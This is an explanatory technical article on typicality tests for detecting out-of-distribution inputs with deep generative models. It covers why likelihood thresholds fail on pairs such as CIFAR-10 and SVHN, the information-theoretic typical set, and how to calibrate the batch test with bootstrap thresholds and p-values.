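# Typicality tests for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

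## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's likelihoods

A typicality test is a statistical test of whether new data come from the same source as a machine learning model's training data. It uses a deep generative model, a neural network that represents the probability distribution of its training data and can therefore assign a likelihood to any new input. The test flags new data whose likelihood is unusually low or unusually high compared with those of the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) proposed the test after an older method, which flagged only low likelihoods, had failed on ordinary image collections.

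An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. A network that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles will still return "truck" or "frog" for a photograph of a house number, because it can only return animal and vehicle labels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, point out that such answers often come with high confidence, so the operator can't rely on the confidence figure for a warning. They list failing sensors and unknown diseases among the things a deployed system may encounter. A system that recognises an OOD input can pass the case to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as areas where detecting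 these inputs matters.

A classifier trained on examples of normal and strange inputs can tell them apart only if someone can specify the strange inputs in advance. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) consider this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary invents them. A generative model needs only normal data, so it has long seemed the natural tool for detecting strange inputs.

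### How a generative model supplies a likelihood

A generative model with parameters $\theta$ defines a probability density $p(x;\theta)$ over inputs $x$. For an image, $x$ is the list of its pixel values, so a 32 by 32 image with three colour channels has $D = 3{,}072$ dimensions. The log-likelihood of $x$ is $\log p(x;\theta)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise its average over the training data. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

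Researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood, either in nats (with the natural logarithm) or in bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 p(x;\theta)}{D}$$

Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. For scale, a model that treated all 256 brightness levels as equally likely would score 8 bits per pixel value.

The probability of a region is the integral of the density over it, so a region can hold a lot of probability either because the density there is high or because the region is large. The distinction between density and probability causes trouble in 3,072 dimensions, though it rarely does in two or three.

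The experiments on typicality use three families of model, which differ in how they arrive at $\log p(x;\theta)$. PixelCNN is an autoregressive model: it takes the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood is then an exact sum,

$$\log p(x;\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1};\theta).$$

Glow, which Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal published in 2018, is a normalizing flow. An invertible network $f$ turns the image into a code $z = f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions, and the model assumes a simple distribution for the codes, normally a standard Gaussian. The rule for changing variables in an integral then gives the likelihood, again exactly:

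$$\log p(x;\theta) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the code. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. For a general network, the determinant in this term would take a great deal of computation. Flows like Glow avoid this by using layers that leave half of their input unchanged and use it to rescale and shift the other half. Each of these layers then has a log-determinant that is just a sum of log scale factors.

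A variational autoencoder (VAE) also works with codes, but many different codes could have produced the same image, and the likelihood is an integral over all of them. There is no practical way to compute that integral exactly. A second network, the encoder $q(z \mid x)$, proposes plausible codes for the image and yields a lower bound:

$$\log p(x;\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z;\theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

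The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the image from its code, and the second measures how far the proposed codes differ from the distribution the model assumes for codes in general. Drawing several codes per image tightens the bound; Choi and colleagues use 16. Likelihood tests are not used with generative adversarial networks, the other well-known family of the period, because their likelihoods are hard even to approximate.

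### The likelihood threshold

The older method goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop's concern was industrial: companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and novel inputs were an important potential source of errors. The test case was a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines carrying several fluids at once. The decision rule puts a one-sided threshold $\tau$ on the log-likelihood:

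$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } \log p(x;\theta) < \tau$$

The reasoning is that training data were sparse where the density is low, so a predictor trained on the same data had little to learn from there and its output deserves little trust. This assumes that OOD inputs receive lower likelihoods than in-distribution ones, which is not guaranteed. Because a density must integrate to one, a model that puts more probability on the training data has less left for all other inputs combined, but it can still assign a very high density to some particular kind of unfamiliar input.

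In an early test described by Morningstar and colleagues, Bishop trained a model on four classes of data, and the likelihood threshold successfully identified inputs from a fifth. But each input was a vector of only 16 numbers, and Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the success was either a coincidence or a result of this low dimension. In 2017, a panel at a workshop on Bayesian inference still recommended the method for deep generative models.

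### Measuring a detector

Detection is a form of hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the model's distribution, and flagging the input means rejecting that hypothesis. A detector can test one input at a time or a batch of $M$ inputs together, assuming they all come from the same source.

A detector can flag an in-distribution input or batch (a type I error) or miss an OOD one (a type II error). The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs or batches that it flags, and the detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs or batches that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

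Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, and it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. If the value is well below 0.5, the scores do carry information, but the detector usually ranks OOD inputs as less suspicious than in-distribution ones.

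Most of the experiments use one public image dataset for training and another for OOD inputs. The images in both must be the same size because the model accepts only one size.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 |
| FashionMNIST | thumbnails of clothing, greyscale | 28 × 28 |
| NotMNIST | letters in many typefaces, greyscale | 28 × 28 |
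| CIFAR-10 | photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 32 × 32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs in 100 other classes, some of them similar | 32 × 32, colour |
| SVHN | photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32, colour |
| CelebA | photographs of celebrities' faces | reduced to 32 × 32, colour |
| ImageNet | photographs of a very wide range of objects | reduced to 32 × 32, colour |

People can easily tell apart the images in these pairings, such as a house number and a horse, so a detector that cannot is hard to trust with subtler differences.

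### Higher likelihoods for the wrong data

In 2018 three groups found that the threshold fails on such pairs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) give the fullest account in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then measured each model's average bits per dimension on its training images, on held-out images from the same dataset, and on images from a different dataset.

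| Glow trained on | Images evaluated | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held out | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (OOD) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held out | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (OOD) | 2.389 |

In both cases the OOD images have the higher likelihood, by more than one bit per dimension. Over the 3,072 dimensions of a colour image, the gap between SVHN and held-out CIFAR-10 is about 3,300 bits. In the histograms, the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 distribution, so a few odd images can't explain the difference in averages. A Glow model trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on held-out SVHN images. The CIFAR-10 model's score on SVHN is only about a third of a bit per dimension worse, even though it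 wasn't trained on any house numbers.

PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same shift as Glow on both pairs of datasets, so the effect occurs whether a model computes the likelihood exactly or only bounds it. A Glow model trained on CelebA also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its own data, and one trained on ImageNet did the same for SVHN and, by a modest margin, for both CIFAR datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

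Swapping the two datasets makes the failure disappear. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images lower likelihoods than digits, as Bishop's rule requires. An engineer who tested only in this direction would conclude that the threshold works. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the failure, but this asymmetry is an important clue.

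Two other groups, working in parallel, measured the problem as detection performance. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a refined PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10 and used its bits per pixel as the anomaly score. The AUROC against SVHN was 0.158, and catching 95% of the house numbers would mean falsely flagging 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Choi and colleagues obtained an even lower AUROC of 0.075 for the same pair with Glow. The asymmetry appeared again in their VAE, which detected FashionMNIST perfectly when trained on MNIST but reached an AUROC of only 0.423 when the datasets were swapped.

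The threshold works on some inputs. With the same PixelCNN++ model, it detected Gaussian noise perfectly and did moderately well on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.748 on Places365. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.524, close to guessing, but for a different reason than it fails on SVHN. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images largely overlap, so a cut-off on either side would help little. The SVHN likelihoods are well separated from those of CIFAR-10, but they are on the opposite side from the one that the rule flags.

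Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise Glow's score on SVHN from 0.075 to 0.925, but it would also reduce the perfect score that Choi and colleagues report for Glow on random noise to zero. In measurements by Nalisnick and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model used 15.773 bits per dimension for random images and only 0.589 for a uniform grey image. Ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs take about 3.4. Neither the noise nor the grey image resembles a photograph, but a rule that flags only high or only low likelihoods can catch only one of them.

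A very high likelihood might itself be a reason to suspect an input. The grey square has a far higher likelihood than any typical training image, yet a model of photographs would practically never generate it. Similarly, Nalisnick and colleagues observed in 2019 that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like the house numbers in SVHN, although SVHN images have higher likelihood. They took this as a sign that samples fall in the model's typical set, which need not include the inputs of highest density.

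Bishop's rule checks whether an input's likelihood is too low, while the typicality test checks whether it is too far from the likelihoods of the training data in either direction. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the average log-likelihood of SVHN images is 0.997 bits per dimension from the training average, compared with 0.078 for held-out CIFAR-10 images, so this distance correctly ranks SVHN as less typical.

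## What a typical set is

The reason for comparing an input's likelihood with the training average comes from information theory. When many independent random quantities occur together, the logarithm of their joint probability is nearly always close to a fixed value, which the entropy of the distribution determines. The typical set consists of the outcomes whose log probability is close to that value, and it usually excludes the most probable outcome.

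### Entropy and the equipartition property

The negative log-probability of an outcome, $-\log p(x)$, measures how surprising the outcome is. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is the average surprise of its own samples:

$$H(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log p(x)]$$

If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a head carries $-\log_2 0.75 = 0.415$ bits of surprise and a tail carries 2 bits, so the entropy is $0.75 \times 0.415 + 0.25 \times 2 = 0.811$ bits per toss.

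For continuous data, $p$ is a density and the same formula gives the differential entropy, whose value depends on the units. Multiplying every pixel value by ten raises the entropy and $-\log p(x)$ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Bobkov and Madiman (2011), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, note that every invertible linear change of the data preserves this difference.

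Now take $n$ independent draws from $p$. For a small margin $\epsilon > 0$, the typical set contains every sequence whose average surprise lies within $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$A_\epsilon^{(n)} = \left\{(x_1,\dots,x_n) : \left| -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i) - H(p) \right| \le \epsilon \right\}$$

The asymptotic equipartition property is that, for any $\epsilon > 0$, the probability that $n$ independent draws form a typical sequence approaches 1 as $n$ grows. It follows from the law of large numbers. Because the draws are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum. Dividing that sum by $n$ gives the average of $n$ independent copies of $-\log p(x)$, each with expected value $H(p)$ by definition, so the average converges to $H(p)$.

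The word "equipartition" refers to how evenly the probability spreads over the typical set. With logarithms to base 2, every typical sequence has a probability between $2^{-n(H+\epsilon)}$ and $2^{-n(H-\epsilon)}$. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are at most $2^{n(H+\epsilon)}$ typical sequences. A data compression code that reserves its short codewords for typical sequences therefore needs only about $nH$ bits for nearly every sequence the source produces.

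Claude Shannon introduced typical sets in 1948. Brockway McMillan and Leo Breiman later extended the idea from independent draws to stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics stay the same over time and can be estimated from any one sufficiently long run. Some papers on classifiers use the term differently. In *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025), for example, a typical set is a range of ordinary activation values in one channel of a network.

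### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose someone tosses the 75% coin 100 times and writes down the results in order. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. Changing one head to a tail divides the probability by three, so all heads is $3^{25} \approx 8.5 \times 10^{11}$ times as probable as any one sequence with 75 heads. But there are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads and only one with 100.

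| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Total probability | Bits per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.415 |
| 90 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.00009 | 0.574 |
| 75 | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.092 | 0.811 |
| 60 | 2.6 × 10⁻³² | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.0004 | 1.049 |
| 50 | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 0.00000005 | 1.208 |

Further down the table, each sequence is less probable, but there are more sequences. The number of sequences times the probability of each is highest at 75 heads, where the surprise per toss equals the entropy.

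For 100 tosses and a margin of 0.1 bits per toss, the typical set contains the sequences with 69 to 81 heads. Only about one in 11,000 possible sequences is in this set, but 100 tosses produce one of them about 87% of the time. For 1,000 tosses, the same margin allows 687 to 813 heads, and fewer than one run in 100,000 falls outside that range. The all-heads sequence is outside the typical set at any length, because its surprise is always 0.415 bits per toss.

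The probabilities within the set are equal only in a loose sense. A sequence with 81 heads is about 530,000 times as probable as one with 69. The definition also depends only on a sequence's probability, so 75 heads followed by 25 tails is as typical as any other arrangement of 75 heads.

### A Gaussian with as many dimensions as an image

The same thing happens with continuous data. Let $x$ have $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and let each coordinate follow an independent Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ is the mean, the negative log-likelihood in nats is

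$$-\log p(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The expected squared distance from the mean is $d\sigma^2$, so the entropy is $\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{d}{2}$. Subtracting it leaves

$$-\log p(x) - H(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} - d\right).$$

A point is therefore exactly typical when its distance from the mean is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about 55.4 standard deviations of a single coordinate.

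Samples vary around this distance because each coordinate's squared deviation from the mean, divided by $\sigma^2$, has variance 2. The coordinates are independent, so these variances add up to $2d$. The formula halves the sum of the squared deviations, which gives the negative log-likelihood a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, about 39 nats. At the mean, which is the most probable point, the squared distance is zero, so the negative log-likelihood is $d/2 = 1{,}536$ nats, or about 39 standard deviations, below the entropy.

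This happens because the density falls steadily with distance from the mean, while the volume available at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$, here $r^{3071}$. Nearly all the probability therefore lies in a thin shell between the region near the mean, where there is very little volume, and the region far out, where there is very little density. Stan, a statistical software project, explains in a tutorial on high-dimensional spaces that the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution. This distribution gives exact bounds for the shell. With $\sigma = 1$, about 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the mean.

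Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian whose mean is a uniform grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but samples from the Gaussian look like noise rather than plain grey.

### High-density regions and minimum-volume sets

A high-density region contains every point whose density exceeds some cut-off. In the Gaussian example, it is a solid ball around the mean. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) traces the interest in typicality to a mismatch between high-density regions and the points one would expect to count as normal.

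A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability, such as 95%. One can build it by starting where the density is highest and adding points in order of decreasing density until the region holds enough probability. The result is a high-density region unless large areas share exactly the same density. For the Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, the 95% minimum-volume set is a ball of radius 56.6 that includes the mean. Bishop's likelihood threshold amounts to testing whether an input lies in such a set.

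For discrete data, the online notes *Lossy Compression* define a counterpart as the smallest set of outcomes with a total probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 100 tosses of the coin and $\delta = 0.05$, this set contains the all-heads sequence, which is added first because it is the most probable, as well as every other sequence with 69 or more heads and most of those with 68.

For compression, a code based on a typical set uses about as many bits as one based on a minimum-volume set. The typical set is not the smallest set of high probability, but the logarithms of the two sets' sizes agree to first order. In the Gaussian example, the ball of radius 54.0 inside the shell takes up less than one part in $10^{60}$ of the volume of the minimum-volume set and holds about 2.5% of the probability, so including or excluding it makes almost no difference to how often samples land in the set.

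The difference between the typical set and the minimum-volume set matters for detection because an OOD input doesn't have to come from the model's distribution. A uniform grey image can turn up even though the Gaussian would practically never produce it. A detector based on the minimum-volume set accepts this image, while one based on the typical set flags it. Since both sets hold nearly all the probability, some critics consider the preference for the typical set arbitrary.

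### From long sequences to a single image

The formal definition concerns a sequence of many draws, but a detector often has to judge one image. The Gaussian example used a single draw and applied the law of large numbers across its 3,072 coordinates instead of across separate draws. Nalisnick and colleagues use the same reasoning for likelihoods that factorise over the dimensions. *SCOPED* (2025), which proposes a detector for diffusion models, also applies the definition to single high-dimensional inputs and uses the Gaussian shell as its example.

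The step works when the log-likelihood is a sum of many terms that depend only weakly on each other. If the terms are independent and similar in size, the standard deviation of their sum grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the average per dimension varies less as $d$ increases. But if some shared property of the image moves most of the terms together, the standard deviation can grow in proportion to $d$, and the variation in the average doesn't shrink. For example, PixelCNN's log-likelihood is always a sum of 3,072 terms, one for each pixel value, but a plain white background makes thousands of those values easy to predict at once.

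The log-likelihood concentrates for a broad family of densities, the log-concave ones, even when the coordinates are not independent. The logarithm of a log-concave density is a concave function, so the density cannot have several separate peaks. Bobkov and Madiman showed that, for any such density in $d$ dimensions, the probability that the negative log-likelihood differs from the entropy by more than $t\sqrt{d}$ falls exponentially with $t$. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities* (Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang, 2015) gives a short proof that the variance of the negative log-likelihood is at most $d$, the best possible bound. In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 55 nats.

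Outside such families, negative log-likelihoods may not concentrate near the entropy. Suppose half of all inputs come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and half from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. In 3,072 dimensions, the negative log-likelihoods form two clusters about 2,129 nats apart. The entropy lies midway between them, roughly 1,065 nats from each, while the standard deviation within a cluster is only 39 nats. For a small margin, the single-input typical set therefore contains almost no samples.

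Whether photographs behave more like the single Gaussian or the mixture is an empirical question. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) knew of concentration results only for log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes, and they point out that neither describes the general distributions practitioners often encounter.

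Measurements on photographs support their caution. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate the log-density of 64-by-64-pixel greyscale ImageNet images. Across 50,000 test images, the highest and lowest densities differed by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. For the same number of samples from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, the factor would be roughly $10^{165}$. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds had high densities, and images full of detailed texture had low ones. Both kinds can appear in a finite dataset because the low-density images occupy an enormously larger volume, which nearly cancels the difference in density.

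These densities are a network's estimates, and nobody can check them against the true values for photographs. But when Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, with 100,000 images each, the networks gave almost the same log-density to every image. Chance variation between training sets is therefore unlikely to explain the estimates, though both networks could share a bias. That bias would have to be huge for the true distribution to be log-concave. The estimated log-densities span over 32,000 nats, whereas the log-density of a log-concave distribution in 4,096 dimensions can have a standard deviation of at most 64 nats.

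One can still define a typical set for single images without assuming that their negative log-densities concentrate around the entropy. Stan's tutorial describes it roughly as the central band of log-density that contains almost all random draws. Such a band exists for any distribution, but for photographs it would have to be very wide, so an OOD image could more easily fall inside it.

Testing a batch of images avoids this difficulty. If the images are independent draws from the model's distribution, they form a sequence of the kind in the original definition, so their average negative log-likelihood approaches the entropy as the batch grows, regardless of how the pixels within each image depend on one another. If the negative log-likelihood of a single image has finite variance, averaging over $M$ images divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. This is true even for the mixture of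 two Gaussians. A large batch contains about equal numbers of draws from the two clusters, so its average is near the entropy even though the values for almost all individual draws are not.

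## How to run the test

To run the test, an operator needs a trained model, its training data and held-out inputs from the same source. Nearly all the work happens before deployment, when the operator measures how much the average likelihood of held-out batches differs from the training average and sets a threshold that few of those batches exceed. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the procedure for inputs with more than 500 dimensions and training sets of more than 25,000 examples.

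### The algorithm

The operator first chooses a batch size $M$, a number of simulated batches $K$ and a nominal false alarm rate. Nalisnick and colleagues used a rate of 1%, which their paper writes as $\alpha = 0.99$ because it refers to the percentile. Four steps come before deployment:

1. Compute the negative log-likelihood of each of the $N$ training inputs and take the average, $\bar{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n;\theta)$.
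2. Compute the negative log-likelihood of each held-out input, then draw $K$ batches of $M$ inputs from the held-out set at random, with replacement. Statisticians call this bootstrap resampling. It imitates the variation between fresh batches without requiring fresh data.
3. For each of these batches, compute the typicality statistic

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \left| -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m;\theta) - \bar{L} \right|.$$

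4. Take the 99th percentile of the $K$ statistics as the threshold.

After deployment only one step remains:

5. Compute the same statistic for each new batch, and flag the batch as OOD if the statistic exceeds the threshold.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first two steps take 50,000 likelihood evaluations plus one for each held-out image. The bootstrap only averages stored values from these evaluations, so changing the batch size or false alarm rate means recomputing the threshold but not the likelihoods.

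Each test requires $M$ likelihood evaluations, a sum and a comparison. The alternatives that Nalisnick and colleagues tried require more computation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of likelihoods rather than their averages, sorts the values, so its computation grows as $M \log M$. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the new inputs with the training data through gradients of the log-likelihood. Its computation is proportional to $NMd$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions, and it requires at least part of the training set at test time. Kernelized Stein discrepancy compares every pair of inputs in the batch, which takes computation proportional to $M^2d$. Nalisnick and colleagues found that these last two methods require too much computation for live decisions on colour images.

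### An invented example

Suppose a model's negative log-likelihoods have a mean of 6,000 nats and a standard deviation of 500 on both the training images and the held-out images, and that they follow a Gaussian distribution. Since 99% of Gaussian values lie within 2.576 standard deviations of the mean, the threshold is $2.576 \times 500/\sqrt{M}$.

For a single image, the threshold is 1,288 nats, so the test accepts anything from 4,712 to 7,288. For ten images, it is 407 nats, and the accepted range for their average shrinks to between 5,593 and 6,407. An average of 5,500 nats, 500 below the training average, is therefore accepted for one image but triggers an alarm for ten, and seven would be enough to trigger it.

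Larger batches make the test more sensitive only if all the inputs come from one source. The single-image test easily flags an image that scores 3,500 nats, but if that image is in a batch with nine others at 6,000 nats, the average is 5,750 and the batch passes. Morningstar and colleagues consider the assumption of a common source a shortcoming, because many applications need a decision about each input. Batches suit data that arrive in natural groups, such as the images from one camera in an hour.

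### Which average to compare with

A model's typical set depends on the model's entropy. No formula gives this entropy for a neural network, but the operator could estimate it by generating many samples from the model and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, then chose to use the average over the training data instead, which statisticians call the resubstitution estimator.

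The two averages estimate different quantities. If $p^*$ is the distribution that produced the data, the training average estimates the cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of real data under the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}[-\log p(x;\theta)] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The average negative log-likelihood of the training data equals the model's entropy if the model matches the data exactly, but the two can differ otherwise. So strictly speaking, the usual version of the test checks whether new inputs have likelihoods similar to those of the training data, which is not quite the same as checking whether they lie in the model's typical set.

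The choice of average greatly affected detection in experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues. They tested a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, with NotMNIST letters as the OOD inputs. With the training average, the test detected 69% of batches of ten and all batches of 25. With model samples, it detected none at either size. For a Glow model trained on ImageNet, switching from the training average to model samples lowered the detection rate for pairs of SVHN images from 78% to 29%, although both versions caught every batch of ten. Model samples did better in only one case, pairs of MNIST digits under the FashionMNIST model. These results come from two Glow models and may not hold for other models. The training average also takes less computation. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, point out that PixelCNN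 has to generate an image one step at a time, so drawing many samples takes a lot of computation.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the poor results mostly to likelihoods being more spread out when they come from samples. A misplaced average could also cause poor results. Suppose that in the invented example the samples average 6,400 nats instead of 6,000. Ordinary batches of 25 then lie about 400 nats from the reference, and the bootstrap raises the threshold to about 633. The test now accepts averages from 5,767 to 7,033, so an OOD batch that averages 6,900 passes, although it is nine standard deviations from the ordinary average. The problem can't be detected from the false alarm rate, which stays near 1%. The NotMNIST result fits this pattern, with detection at zero and false alarms of only 3% and 6%.

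Later work often takes the average from held-out data instead. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) defines the typicality score this way. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) do the same in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, where they apply the single-input test to recordings of brain activity. They cite earlier experiments in which the difference was negligible. This is unsurprising for single inputs, because the gap between the two averages is usually small compared with the spread of individual likelihoods. The gap matters more for large batches, whose average likelihoods vary much less.

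### Why the threshold needs held-out data

A model fits its training inputs better than new ones from the same source. For the CIFAR-10 Glow model described earlier, held-out images averaged 0.078 bits per dimension more than training images, or about 166 nats per image. In the invented example, where the standard deviation is 500 nats, a threshold calculated from training images would be 129 nats for batches of 100. With a gap of 166 nats, about three-quarters of ordinary new batches would exceed that threshold. Calibrating on held-out data instead accounts for the gap.

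Nalisnick and colleagues took 5,000 images from each dataset's standard test split for the bootstrap and another 5,000 to measure performance. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. In practice, an operator would set aside the held-out inputs before training the model.

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) drew only $K = 50$ bootstrap batches. The 99th percentile then lies between the largest and second-largest values, so the threshold depends on one or two extreme batches. If the threshold is the largest of 50 independent statistics from ordinary batches, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 50) distribution, a result used in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021). The rate averages 1/51, or about 2%, but exceeds 5% in roughly one calibration out of 13. Bootstrap batches from a shared pool of 5,000 images are not fully independent,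 but they nearly are when the batch size $M$ is small.

The measured false alarm rates are consistent with such a coarse threshold. At a nominal rate of 1%, Nalisnick and colleagues observed 0% to 2% with Glow and 3% to 5% with PixelCNN and the VAE. Uneven false alarm rates make some detection rates harder to compare. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the typicality test detected 56% of pairs of MNIST digits, while a standard t-test on the same likelihoods detected 23%. But the typicality test also flagged 3% of ordinary FashionMNIST pairs, and the t-test only 1%, so part of the typicality test's advantage may come from a looser threshold.

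Nalisnick and colleagues found that increasing $K$ beyond 50 didn't change performance markedly. But a larger $K$ makes the false alarm rate more predictable, and it takes almost no extra computation once the likelihoods are stored. With 1,000 independent batches, the true rate would typically fall within about 0.3 percentage points of 1%. More bootstrap batches can't make up for a small held-out set, though. If the held-out images happen to have an unusual average, that error carries over to every bootstrap batch and matters more as $M$ approaches the size of the set.

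### Three rules for a single input

When $M = 1$, the operator doesn't need the bootstrap. Bergamin and colleagues compute the statistic for every held-out input and set the threshold from the resulting distribution. With 5,000 held-out inputs and a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is the value that 50 of the statistics exceed.

The operator can also use the distribution of held-out likelihoods to define "unusual" in other ways. The original statistic measures distance from the mean, so the range of accepted values is centred on the mean. A second rule flags equal shares at both ends, such as the lowest and highest 0.5%. For a third, the operator fits a smooth density curve to the held-out likelihoods and flags any input whose likelihood falls where the curve is low, because such values are rare. Morningstar and colleagues' density of states method applies this idea to several statistics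 at once.

The three rules agree when the values follow a symmetric curve with one peak. The example below shows how they differ on a skewed curve. It keeps the invented mean of 6,000 nats and standard deviation of 500, but the negative log-likelihoods start at 5,000 and trail off slowly towards high values. (Each value is 5,000 plus a gamma variable with shape 4 and scale 250.) All three rules have a false alarm rate of 1%.

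| Rule | Accepted range (nats) | Input at 4,700 | Input at 5,130 | Input at 7,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 4,489 to 7,511 | accept | accept | flag |
| Equal tails | 5,168 to 7,744 | flag | flag | accept |
| Rarity of the value | 5,098 to 7,537 | flag | accept | flag |

The input at 4,700 nats is the most worrying case. No ordinary input scores below 5,000, but the distance rule accepts this one because the long upper tail widens the accepted range on both sides. All of the rule's false alarms come from the low-likelihood end, while an input with a suspiciously high likelihood can pass. The test was invented to catch such inputs, so this is a serious weakness when the values are skewed in this direction. With the opposite skew, the rule could instead accept inputs with suspiciously low likelihoods.

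A histogram of the held-out values will usually show whether they are skewed. If it has two separate peaks, only the rarity rule works properly. With the mixture of two Gaussians described earlier, an input whose value exactly equals the entropy gets a typicality statistic of zero, the most typical score possible, even though the mixture almost never produces such a value. The equal-tails rule would also accept it. However, the rarity rule requires choosing how smooth to make the density curve, and the curve is least reliable in the tails, where there are few data.

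The choice matters less for larger batches because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent values approach a Gaussian distribution, so the skew shrinks as $M$ grows. The gamma distribution above has a skewness of 1, which falls to 0.2 for averages of 25 values.

### Turning the statistic into a p-value

A threshold gives only a yes or no. An empirical p-value also indicates how unusual an input is compared with the held-out data. Let $S_1,\dots,S_n$ be the scores of $n$ held-out inputs and $S$ the score of the new one, with higher scores more suspicious. Then

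$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

If 24 of 5,000 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 25/5,001, or about 0.005. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.01 gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%, averaged over possible held-out sets. The same formula works for batches if each $S_i$ is the score of a separate held-out batch.

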